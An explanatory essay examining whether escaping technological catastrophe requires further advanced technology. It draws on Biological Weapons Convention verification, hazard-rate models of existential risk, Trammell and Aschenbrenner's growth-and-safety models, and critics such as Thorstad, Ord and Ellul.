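# Does escaping technological catastrophe require further advanced technology?

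## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Technological catastrophic risk is the danger that inventions such as nuclear weapons or engineered viruses will cause harm on a global scale. Some writers on humanity's long-term future make the dependence claim, which is that every plausible way to escape this danger needs advanced technology, whether to monitor dangerous work, protect people from it or help governments cooperate. Critics reply that restraint, sound institutions or fairly simple protective measures could be enough. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "technology", "escape" and "need" each have a wide and a narrow meaning.

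The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, shows the difficulty on a small scale. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it has no formal arrangements for verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. South Africa ratified it in November 1975 and later ran a covert biological weapons programme, Project Coast, with a staff small enough for a government to hide without much trouble. The programme's records are missing or destroyed, but researchers estimate that its lead officer had about 20 scientists and 145 employees under him at its height, according to Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026).

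A future programme might be even harder to find. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, warn that inspectors who looked only at the highest-security laboratories would miss too much, since a weapon could come from a network of small laboratories with benchtop DNA synthesisers and AI design tools. They think it is impossible to verify all biological research, because the same work can serve both medicine and weapons. They propose combining paperwork with equipment. The paperwork includes national declarations, the health reports that states already send to the World Health Organization, and records of how each state has put its obligations into law. The equipment includes AI-enabled satellite imaging and portable DNA sequencers. The two sides of the wider debate disagree about whether measures like the paperwork could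 do the job without further technology like the equipment.

Fifty years of experience with the Biological Weapons Convention leave the question open. Biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators had feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the Convention a major part of the credit. That is some evidence that law can work without further advanced technology, though weapons that are hard to control might have stayed rare anyway. Talks on a legally binding protocol stopped in 2001. The current working group has made more progress. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of a draft report, formally or informally, with five working days left in December. But some of the verification text they were still settling concerns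 only what future discussions might cover. Equipment such as a sequencer can identify a pathogen, but it would not supply the political will to act on the result. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the Convention's effectiveness depends on, among other things, states' willingness to act on their commitments.

### Catastrophe and escape

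Writers set different thresholds for catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it at several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, as a subset. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work supplies many of the claims in this dispute, sets a higher threshold for what he calls civilisational devastation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that defends political liberty and technological progress against his proposals, quotes one of his criteria, a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The lower threshold suits a general debate about catastrophe, but the choice affects the answer. For example, stockpiled masks might keep a pandemic from killing a billion people but still leave ten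 million dead. The masks could then have averted an existential disaster, but the pandemic would still be a catastrophe by the lower threshold.

Escape means more than getting through one crisis. If two nuclear powers step back from war, they have averted a disaster, and next year they face each other with the same missiles. What has to change is the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given survival so far. Add up the hazard rate over a period of length T and the result is the cumulative risk for that period, H(T). The chance of getting through without a catastrophe is then

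P(no catastrophe by T) = e^(−H(T)).

A constant catastrophe risk of 0.1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand years, and less than one chance in 20,000 over ten thousand years. If the risk started at the same level but halved every century, the yearly risks would never add up to more than 0.2, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever would be about 82 per cent. Long-run survival is possible only if the sum of the yearly risks over all future time is finite. Escape therefore means a lasting fall in the hazard rate to a low level. The hypothesis that risk is high now but will later fall in this way is called the "time of perils".

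Many who accept the hypothesis expect the fall in risk to come with technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that technology could give it. But maturity and escape are separate ideas. A civilisation might become safe long before it had invented everything, and a mature one would also know how to make every weapon. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* includes a model that assumes maturity is stable and only the path to it is dangerous. In that model, a civilisation that discovered all technologies at once would be safe, while one that discovers them in an unlucky order may not be. The model's results therefore offer little reassurance to anyone who doubts that maturity is stable.

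### State risk and transition risk

Two kinds of risk contribute to the hazard rate. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, a world with nuclear arsenals runs some chance of nuclear war every year. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from developing or introducing a new technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes this distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives the creation of the first artificial superintelligence as its example of transition risk. According to the paper, the danger spikes around that event and then probably stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence can prevent later ones.

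Ten more years of waiting add ten years of state risk, but a transition risk does not grow with delay and may shrink if people use the time to prepare. Andy Fitch, interviewing the philosopher Toby Ord, drew the lesson that societies should address state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. Doing both is hard when the remedy for a state risk is a technology that carries its own transition risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, he judges the state risk of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, and this is a large part of why he regards fast progress in computer hardware as undesirable. So a person can believe that humanity will eventually need some technology and still want it to come late.

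### What counts as advanced technology

Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), uses "technology" in a wide sense that includes "not only gadgets but also methods, techniques and institution design principles". This sense works for explaining long-term economic growth, which is his purpose there, but it is unsuitable for the claim that escaping technological catastrophe requires further advanced technology. If a better voting rule or a well-drafted treaty counts as technology, then any escape would use technology, so the claim would be true by definition and offer no guidance on what to do.

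The claim is open to dispute again if "advanced technology" is used in a narrower sense, to mean tools and processes that nobody could make or run without modern, research-based industry. A tool's name is often not enough to show whether it counts as advanced, because that depends on which form of the tool is used.

| Tool | Simple form | Advanced form that exists | Form nobody has yet built |
|---|---|---|---|
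| Census | Clerks who count households on paper | A linked digital population register | A register that flags dangerous intentions reliably |
| Vaccine | Cowpox material against smallpox, as in 1796 | Messenger-RNA vaccines | A vaccine within days against a virus nobody has seen before |
| Seismometer | A pendulum that writes on paper | A global digital network that tells nuclear tests from earthquakes | A network that detects a test of any size |
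| Satellite | None | Imaging satellites | Continuous, automatic inspection of every site on Earth |

A satellite is therefore always high technology in the relevant sense, while a census, a vaccine or a seismometer may or may not be. A census taken by clerks with paper forms does not count, for example, but a linked digital register does. The table also separates technology that exists from technology that does not. The institutional route depends on this second distinction, because it means escape through norms, law, treaties and organisation, using no technology beyond today's. Diplomats may still use satellite photographs and digital seismic networks, provided these already exist.

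Sorting tools one at a time has limits, because a tool's effects also depend on what surrounds it. Michael Nielsen (2023) makes this point about the destructive power of inventions in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Fire is much easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighting equipment, institutions and laws. Similarly, a portable sequencer offers little protection in a country with no public health service to use it. Anyone who credits a success to technology alone, or to institutions alone, has to show that the other did not contribute.

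### Three versions of the claim

The strong form of the dependence claim, the new-capability version, is that escape needs technology that does not yet exist, so the chance of escape without it is at or near zero. The weak form, the existing-capability version, is that escape needs advanced technology but existing technology may be enough. The comparative version is that escape is possible without new technology but less likely than with it.

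Evidence for one version of the claim can be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. Suppose inspectors using today's portable sequencers caught a weapons programme that inspectors with only notebooks would have missed. This would support the existing-capability version but not the new-capability version, because the sequencers were already available. If such successes became routine, they would be evidence against the new-capability version.

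Bostrom gives a real example in his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless governance changes greatly. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says it is plausible that a state using "currently available technologies to the fullest extent" could stabilise a considerable part of the danger from individuals and small groups. He adds that expected advances in surveillance will greatly expand the protection. His view of current technologies is hard to reconcile with the new-capability version, at least for that part of the danger. His remark about future advances supports only the comparative version, because a tool can help greatly without being indispensable.

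Defenders of the comparative version, which says that new technology raises the chance of escape, have to weigh the risk a technology removes against the risk it adds. A cheap DNA synthesiser, for example, might speed up both the design of vaccines and the making of weapons. The failure of an institution also does not show that a machine would have succeeded. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification protocol, and talks on one stopped in 2001. This long gap is what one would expect if the obstacle were political, and better instruments would not remove a political obstacle.

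### Particular tools and general growth

Suppose that enforcing the ban on biological weapons required a new sequencer that could recognise an engineered microbe in the field. Someone should then build it, but it would not follow that the world needs cheaper rockets or a larger economy. Defenders of the dependence claim sometimes go straight from the need for particular tools to a need for technological growth in general, but the second claim requires its own argument.

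One such argument is that tools depend on earlier technologies. A sequencer relies on optics, chemistry and microchips, and a society that had ended research in all of these might be unable to produce one. How much general progress a tool requires is a factual question, and the answer varies by tool. An improved sensor may need very little.

General growth also produces dangers and remedies together. Bostrom notes that biotechnology might make it possible to design a virus as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV, and that it can also help provide better diagnostics, vaccines and antiviral drugs. The order in which these arrive matters a good deal, so differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first. In another passage that Nielsen reproduces, Bostrom recommends boosting tools that monitor disease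 outbreaks or detect covert weapons programmes, and advises thinking twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines.

Nielsen doubts that the market will do this sorting on its own, because many aspects of safety are roughly public goods, which markets undersupply. If he is right, the past benefits of growth are weak evidence that more growth will produce the particular tools needed to escape catastrophe.

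### The argument in five premises

With these terms fixed, the case for the dependence claim looks like this:

1. At today's level of technology, the yearly risk of catastrophe is above zero and does not fall by itself.
2. Going back to an earlier level of technology is unavailable or unsafe.
3. Restraint, meaning that people refrain from making or using dangerous things, works only with monitoring that needs advanced technology.
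4. Protection against what restraint misses needs advanced technology.
5. Making people and institutions good enough to do without such monitoring and protection would itself need advanced technology.

Therefore every plausible escape from technological catastrophic risk needs advanced technology.

The conclusion follows only on the assumption that the premises cover every route. Nielsen suspects that there are ways out other than the intensive surveillance Bostrom describes, though he does not describe them. He calls the habit of answering each technological danger with more technology "technological solutionism" (missile shields for nuclear weapons, real-time vaccines for engineered disease), and he is uneasy about the power it gives to those who control the technology. His unease does not refute any premise, but it is a reason to check whether people who build things for a living drew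 up the list of options.

Premise (1) is a claim about state risk, and Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a rocket that cannot stay in mid-air expresses the same idea. The forecasts that people might cite for it include transition risk as well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses figures from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the total risk of catastrophe by 2100 at about 9 per cent and subject experts put it at 20 per cent. Spread evenly over some 78 years, those figures come to roughly 0.12 and 0.29 per cent a year. The forecasters were judging a world in which technology keeps advancing, and their totals include natural disasters as well as technological ones, so the risk in a world that stayed at today's level of technology could be a good deal lower.

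If premise (1) is false, standing still would be an escape, but the world would have to keep standing still, and somebody would have to stop people from inventing dangerous things. A halt therefore avoids advanced technology only if this restraint is possible without it, and premise (3) is that it isn't. The same applies if premise (2) is false. A return to simpler technology would then be possible and safe, but it would still have to last, and a society that had given up a weapon would need some way of noticing when a neighbour began to rebuild it.

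Premises (3) and (4) are best considered together, because the dependence claim can survive if only one of them is false. If premise (3) is false, states can enforce a ban with declarations, whistle-blowers and ordinary police work, though some violators may evade it. If protection from those violators needs advanced technology, the dependence claim still holds for those cases, even if the ban otherwise works well. The claim fails if such cases are negligible or simple measures can deal with them. If only premise (4) is false, masks, stockpiles and quarantine are adequate against the occasional violation, but restraint would still need advanced monitoring unless these measures were so good that restraint hardly mattered.

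If premise (5) alone were false, the claim would suffer more damage. If education, law and patient diplomacy could make people and institutions trustworthy enough with existing means, the institutional route would be open and the new-capability version would be false. If they could do so with only paper and clerks, the existing-capability version would also be false.

The argument then works only if "advanced technology" has the same sense throughout. To establish the new-capability version, premises (3), (4) and (5) must each hold for technology that nobody has yet built, so one adequate route that relies on present-day satellites and vaccines is enough to refute it. The comparative version is harder to refute because it replaces "needs" with "works better with", which is consistent with any number of institutional successes. But its defenders must estimate how much state risk a new technology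 would remove and how much transition risk the world would run to get it.

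## Whether halting technology leaves the danger in place

Bostrom compares humanity's present condition to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and drift through space for even longer, but in mid-air it is burning fuel that will soon run out. If the crew throttled back until the rocket only hovered, it would stay up a little longer and then crash. Bostrom would rather they kept enough thrust to escape Earth's gravity, although this burns fuel faster, because the rocket needs no fuel once it is in space. He likewise thinks humanity should aim for a course that leads somewhere safe, even if it passes through conditions that could not last.

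The comparison supports premise (1), that at today's level of technology the yearly risk of catastrophe is above zero and does not fall by itself, but it also assumes that premise. A hovering rocket crashes because its fuel is finite and the crew cannot refill the tank. A civilisation that stopped inventing would be in the same position only if its people had no other way to lower the yearly risk. Bostrom himself points out that engineers can calculate how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, whereas nobody knows how to minimise existential risk.

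He adds a diagram with three axes: technology, coordination, and insight into how to use what technology makes possible. Ideally, humanity would be far along all three. It ultimately needs more of each, he writes, but the shortest path may not be the best one. A civilisation that gained certain capabilities before it had enough coordination and insight might always be doomed. The diagram therefore allows for a long pause in technology while coordination and insight catch up.

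Bostrom's remark that humanity ultimately needs more technology also depends on his goals for humanity. He counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself, because it would forfeit most of what humanity could become. He also notes that a stagnant civilisation might not outlast the Earth, which the brightening Sun will make uninhabitable in perhaps a billion years. Someone who only wants to avoid nuclear war and engineered plagues for the next ten thousand years can set both reasons aside.

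### Why a constant risk is fatal in the end

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the mathematical version of the argument. It considers only existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In its simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level brings dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines. The hazard rate h(A) is the net result, and the paper assumes that it is never zero.

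If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays constant forever. The cumulative risk H then grows without limit, and the chance of lasting survival, e^(−H), falls to zero.

A yearly risk that falls towards zero can still make catastrophe inevitable if it falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed. Every doubling of t then adds the same amount to the cumulative risk H, so H grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

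To find out what faster progress does to H, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

H = ∫ h(A) × (dt/dA) dA

Here dt/dA is the time civilisation takes, at technology level A, to advance by one unit. Faster progress makes dt/dA smaller and does not change h(A), so civilisation faces the same dangers but spends less time exposed to each.

A civilisation might have to pass through three stages before it is safe: 50 years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, 100 years at 0.3 per cent and another 50 years at 0.1 per cent. Its cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.40, which gives a 67 per cent chance of survival. If it moves through the stages twice as fast, its cumulative risk falls to 0.20 and its chance of survival rises to 82 per cent. People living at the time might still think the acceleration a mistake, because the worst stage would begin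 after 25 years instead of 50. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this impression as a possible "illusion of risky growth" in their conference slides of January 2025.

The result holds only if technology eventually reaches stages where the risk is low enough. If it never does, H is infinite at either pace, and a temporary burst of progress makes no difference. A permanent acceleration might still help, because it can make a risk that falls too slowly fall fast enough to keep H finite.

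### How growing richer could lower the risk

So far nothing in the model gives a reason to expect a safe level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has raised the risk up to now, anyone who speeds it up for safety's sake is acting on "the blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

Their second model supplies a reason, which is wealth. Technology now makes the world more dangerous whenever policy stays the same. But it also makes people richer, and a planner can give up some consumption to buy safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. If x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, the hazard rate is

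h = c × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger and β how strongly sacrifice reduces it. The condition β > α means that a society could always become safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all the gains from growth on protection. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, technology doubles, x halves, and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it falls by half.

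A poor society has urgent uses for its income, so the planner accepts dangerous technologies and the risk rises. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point the planner starts to sacrifice consumption for safety and the risk falls. The result is an inverted U, known as a Kuznets curve, which some economists had earlier used to describe pollution. Aschenbrenner (2019) had already proposed, in a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, that existential risk might follow such a curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds the same tendency in standard economic models, in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth, and describes these models as consistent with the data. It also explains why Aschenbrenner's early work could favour faster growth even though growth raised the yearly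 risk for a time, because a society that gets rich sooner turns to safety sooner and spends fewer years in danger.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, whether the risk falls fast enough for civilisation to survive depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If a doubling of income halves the value of the next pound, the risk falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If the next pound loses value more slowly than that, the risk levels off above zero. Civilisation has a chance of lasting survival only if the next pound loses value faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this last case is the realistic one, and cite several economic studies.

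A simulation of the model begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The risk reaches about 0.1 per cent a year in the present, peaks some 25 years from now and then declines. In the long run it falls by 0.4 per cent a year, halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving for ever, counted from today, is about 65 per cent.

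They then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years overnight. Civilisation skips a decade of exposure, which lowers H by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. So in this example, ten years of progress does little for survival, even at no cost and with no dangerous side effects.

None of these figures is a forecast. The 0.1 per cent comes from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which adopted it to calculate a discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the other settings so that the rise and fall would be easy to see on a graph.

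### The growth rate with the least risk

The 2024 version of the paper is mostly about whether speeding up lowers the risk. In the December 2025 version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead look for the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk. They say that this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high", and that below it a society does not have to choose between consumption and safety. They also criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

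The new version weighs state risk against transition risk. According to a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), from the business publication 2PM, faster growth increases transition risk if the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then have an upper limit, but it stays above zero if there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe" and that zero growth is never the safe option.

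That conclusion depends heavily on the word "eventual". Suppose a halted world ran a risk of one in a million per year. It would last a million years on average, yet Trammell and Aschenbrenner's measure would rank it below a growing world with a 99 per cent chance of destroying itself this century and a 1 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Asteroids and other natural dangers limit survival in any case, and these are typically state risks too, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave them out of the model, but cite an estimate that puts the risk of human extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 per year. If people could reduce the technological risk in a halted world to about that level, very little danger from technology would remain.

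Over shorter periods, a halt can be the safer choice even if it holds risk at the level assumed for today. The civilisation in the earlier example faces 50 years at 0.1 per cent a year, 100 years at 0.3 per cent and 50 years at 0.1 per cent before it is safe. If it carries on, its cumulative risk reaches 0.40 after 200 years and then stops growing. If it halts permanently during the first stage, its cumulative risk reaches 0.40 only after 400 years, but keeps growing. The halt is therefore safer over the next three centuries but more dangerous over the next thousand years.

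A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online discussion of the early draft, likewise wrote that stagnation might be better than climbing the "risk mountain" if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can answer that the halted world will still end some day. The disagreement is then partly about how far ahead to look, a question of values that their model cannot settle.

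### What has to bring the risk down

For civilisation to survive indefinitely, the yearly risk of catastrophe has to fall, but new technology is not the only way to lower it. Suppose two nuclear powers agree to store their warheads away from their missiles and to give commanders an hour to check a warning of attack, instead of the minutes they have now. This would lower the chance of an accidental war without any new invention. If better institutions reduced the yearly risk along the same path as new technology would have, the chance of survival would be the same.

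Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own work gives this point considerable support. In their model of wealth, policy lowers the risk through bans and spending on safety, and technology helps only by making people rich enough to want such policies. They write that one way growth reduces danger is by hastening the day "when regulation is severe". They also find that a lasting gain in wealth affects safety much as a fall in the rate at which the planner discounts the future does. So a society that came to care more about its descendants would behave somewhat like a richer one.

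Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a cautionary example in which the hazard rate is A × (1 + t)^(−2). Here A is the level of the technology that people are speeding up, and the second factor represents policies and tools that make the world safer over time and do not depend on that technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is finite when k is below 1. An acceleration that pushes k above 1 makes cumulative risk infinite and survival impossible. Freezing the technology sets k to zero, so cumulative risk is exactly 1 and the chance of surviving for ever is 37 per cent. With k at one half, the chance is only 14 per cent. This is a toy model, but it shows that a halt leads to certain disaster only if nothing else is making the world safer. Because the second factor includes tools as well as policies, the example does not show that policies alone could do this.

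The ten-year leap can also be compared with institutional reform. A 65 per cent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, and the leap removes 0.011 of it. A reform that lowered each future year's risk by 2.6 per cent of what it would otherwise be would remove the same amount. A reform that lowered it by a tenth would add nearly three percentage points to the chance of survival, about four times as much as the leap. This assumes that the reform costs nothing and that nobody responds to it by taking more risks elsewhere, but the calculation for the leap makes equally generous assumptions.

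A defender of the dependence claim can reply that institutions would run out of improvements. In the wealth model, a society with frozen technology can keep making itself safer only by consuming less and less, and its risk approaches zero only as its consumption does. The society therefore needs growth to bring the risk toward zero without giving up its consumption. But this result depends on the assumption that safety is something people buy. The model leaves out the possibility that people get better at safety without spending more, as an air force might by studying its near misses and changing its procedures. Evidence would be needed to show how far such learning could go without new equipment. Most of it would probably become harder with time, and it is hard to believe that procedures alone could keep reducing the danger for ever.

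Durability is a more serious difficulty. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about the risk in very distant centuries. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he asks whether institutions founded now to fight such risks would "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence". No human institution has lasted nearly that long. But protective equipment also needs people to maintain it, replace it and refrain from misusing it, so a technological escape depends on lasting institutions too.

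Both routes look better if the goal is to survive for a limited period rather than for ever. At a steady risk of 0.001 per cent a year, civilisation would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand years. Reaching that level from 0.1 per cent would take a hundredfold reduction, and nobody has shown whether institutions could achieve it with present technology.

The risk in a halted world could also change over time. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on the debate over technological risk, disputes the idea that freezing technology would freeze society too, and uses this point against people who think a halt is safe. A world without new inventions could indeed become more dangerous, for example if more states acquired the weapons that a few already have, but it could also become less dangerous if the states with those weapons disarmed. The essay accepts that halting technology and continuing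 it both carry dangers, and that people can reasonably disagree about which are worse.

If "does not fall by itself" in premise (1) means that the risk will not fall unless people act, the premise is very likely true, but it leaves open what they should do. If the phrase means that the risk will not fall without new technology, it already contains much of the conclusion it is supposed to support, and these models do not establish the premise.

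The models also treat technology as a single quantity, so they leave out differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down research in general.

### When the danger comes from new inventions

Premise (1) would be false if all the danger came from introducing new technologies rather than living with old ones. The Stanford economist Chad Jones built a model of this kind in 2016 and called it "Russian roulette". In this model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, each new technology is a pull of the trigger. If each one carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a society that develops thirty has a 74 per cent chance of survival, whether it takes thirty years or three hundred. A society that stops after ten has a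 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, because it runs no further risk. Under some assumptions about how people value consumption, the best plan in Jones's model is to develop technology up to a certain level and then stop.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a complete halt is the safest course if the danger comes only from new inventions. The effect of changing the pace of invention is less clear, because it depends on how the yearly risk responds. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, because society faces twice the risk for half as long. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because laboratories have less time to learn from one another's accidents, the total risk doubles.

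Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that good policy makes speed less dangerous, because a planner who sees more risky experiments at once will spend more on safety, and some of that spending covers many experiments. Monitoring waste water for new pathogens, for instance, protects against every laboratory in a city at no extra cost per laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety cabinets. They acknowledge that their model exaggerates the savings from shared safety measures and say that it is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk.

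It is hard to believe that all risk is transition risk, because nuclear-armed states could fight a war tomorrow without inventing anything. But the smaller the danger from existing technology and the greater the danger from the next inventions, the longer a halt remains the safer choice. Jones's later work on artificial intelligence also supports caution. According to *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article that favours faster progress, he finds that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, though people might reasonably accept more risk if AI could lengthen their lives.

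Unlike a permanent halt, a temporary pause only delays the dangerous invention. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company developing advanced AI, in which operating the current system is a state risk and creating a stronger one is a transition risk. A pause postpones the transition risk while the state risk continues, so considering only these two risks, the delay increases the total danger.

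Safety research done during a delay can make the delay worthwhile, because it makes all later systems less dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, the company's usual course has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Doing safety research first and then following the original development path reduces this to 8 per cent, even if the research is considerably less productive than the scenario otherwise assumes. These figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Still, the result shows why the length of a delay is a poor guide to its value, which depends on whether people use the time to learn how to handle the next technology.

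### Whether the risk will fall at all

The hopeful part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument requires a planner who balances consumption against safety optimally. Actual governments may be far from doing this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people who care little about the distant future. They also cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, although they think this greatly understates the effort because it omits the cost of regulation and much of the spending on smaller disasters.

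They accept that poor policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth, but argue that slowing down would lower the total risk only if the policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the advantage of becoming rich sooner. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow down, though it could as easily fall on those who favor faster growth. If a government has neglected cheap safety measures for decades, there is some reason to doubt that it will pay for expensive ones when it is richer.

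Thorstad goes further and thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. He is mainly arguing against the belief that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, but his calculations also show that the hypothesis supports a long future only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten. If that risk never fell, the expected future would be worth only four centuries like the present one, whereas a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a century would make it worth nearly a thousand.

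According to *Summary*, an online digest of one of his papers, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's early model made consumption the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If they do, a richer society willing to consume less would have no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

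Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. It does treat technology itself as a source of danger, but it also assumes that spending on safety can always outpace that danger (the condition β > α). They assume this because otherwise survival would be impossible and the speed of growth would make no difference. That is a fair reason to study the case, but it isn't evidence that the condition holds in reality. Defences might stay cheaper than the attacks they have to stop, or a single attacker might be able to cause more harm than any budget could prevent. So although Thorstad's objection was aimed at the earlier model, much of it still applies to the newer one.

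If Thorstad is right, the dependence claim gains little. Premise (1) would look stronger, since halting technology would not reduce the risk. But new technology would not reduce it either, so the claim that every plausible escape needs advanced technology would be true only because there were no plausible escapes.

### Whether progress brings the end forward

Progress might bring catastrophe sooner even if it does not make catastrophe more likely. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord asks what would happen if every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, moved ahead by one year. The usual answer is that people would be better off from then on, because life has tended to improve. Ord points out that this answer ignores the possibility that humanity would also end sooner.

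If humanity ends on a date that progress cannot change, for instance when the Sun burns out, advancing progress by a year is a gain. People skip a year at today's quality of life and get an extra year at the much higher quality of the final period. But if progress itself causes the end, for instance through a weapon that is easy to make and destroys humanity soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year with nothing to replace it. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

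Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the chance of survival, while Ord counts the years lost if catastrophe comes sooner, so their conclusions need not conflict. Suppose an invention has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and faster progress brings it forward from 2100 to 2090. The chance of survival is 90 per cent either way, but if the catastrophe happens, everyone loses ten years. Where the danger comes from staying at a risky level of technology, however, faster progress can prevent the catastrophe altogether, and Ord's simple picture of an end that moves forward by exactly one year no longer applies.

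Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely. He says he is not arguing against progress and accepts that it may still be better than stasis, so his argument does not support a permanent halt. It does weaken the case for expecting future benefits from past ones, because rising living standards do not show whether the same inventions have been shortening humanity's future. If moving everything forward proved harmful, he suggests, it might be better to advance moral and institutional progress and perhaps to delay science, technology and economic growth. That would fit Bostrom's warning that coordination and insight may have to come first, provided that societies can improve their institutions without the wealth that technological growth has helped to supply.

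## Whether humanity could give up technology it already has

Halting technology at today's level would leave existing nuclear weapons in place. A more drastic remedy is to return to a level at which nobody had them. Premise (2) is that such a return is unavailable or unsafe. It is unavailable if people could not carry it out or make it last, and unsafe if the simpler world would be about as dangerous as this one.

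### The case for going back

Much of the reasoning behind the case comes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" for any method people have rationally devised for efficiency, whether in factories, offices or propaganda. Ellul argued that technique perpetuates itself, because each method creates problems that only further methods seem able to solve, and that its good and bad effects cannot be separated. He was diagnosing a problem and did not propose to dismantle industry.

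FC (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, proposed that humanity give up technology it already has. FC was the pen name of Theodore Kaczynski, an American former mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, he sent newspapers the 35,000-word manifesto and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. His crimes have no bearing on whether his reasoning is sound.

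Kaczynski held that modern technologies depend on one another so closely that anyone who keeps some will end up keeping most. A government that wants to feed the poor, for example, needs farm machinery, factories, transport and rapid communications. He also argued that technology can regress. Water wheels survived the fall of Rome because a village craftsman could build one without outside help, but aqueducts depended on a large organisation and decayed when it broke down. Most inventions since the Industrial Revolution also depend on large organisations. A refrigerator, for instance, requires factory-made parts, a suitable gas and a steady supply of electricity. Kaczynski thought that if people lost such things for a generation, they would need centuries to rebuild them.

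Rome's loss of its aqueducts is a fair counterexample to the claim that technological regression is impossible. But Rome lost them through political breakdown, so the example is poor evidence that a society could give up its technology on purpose.

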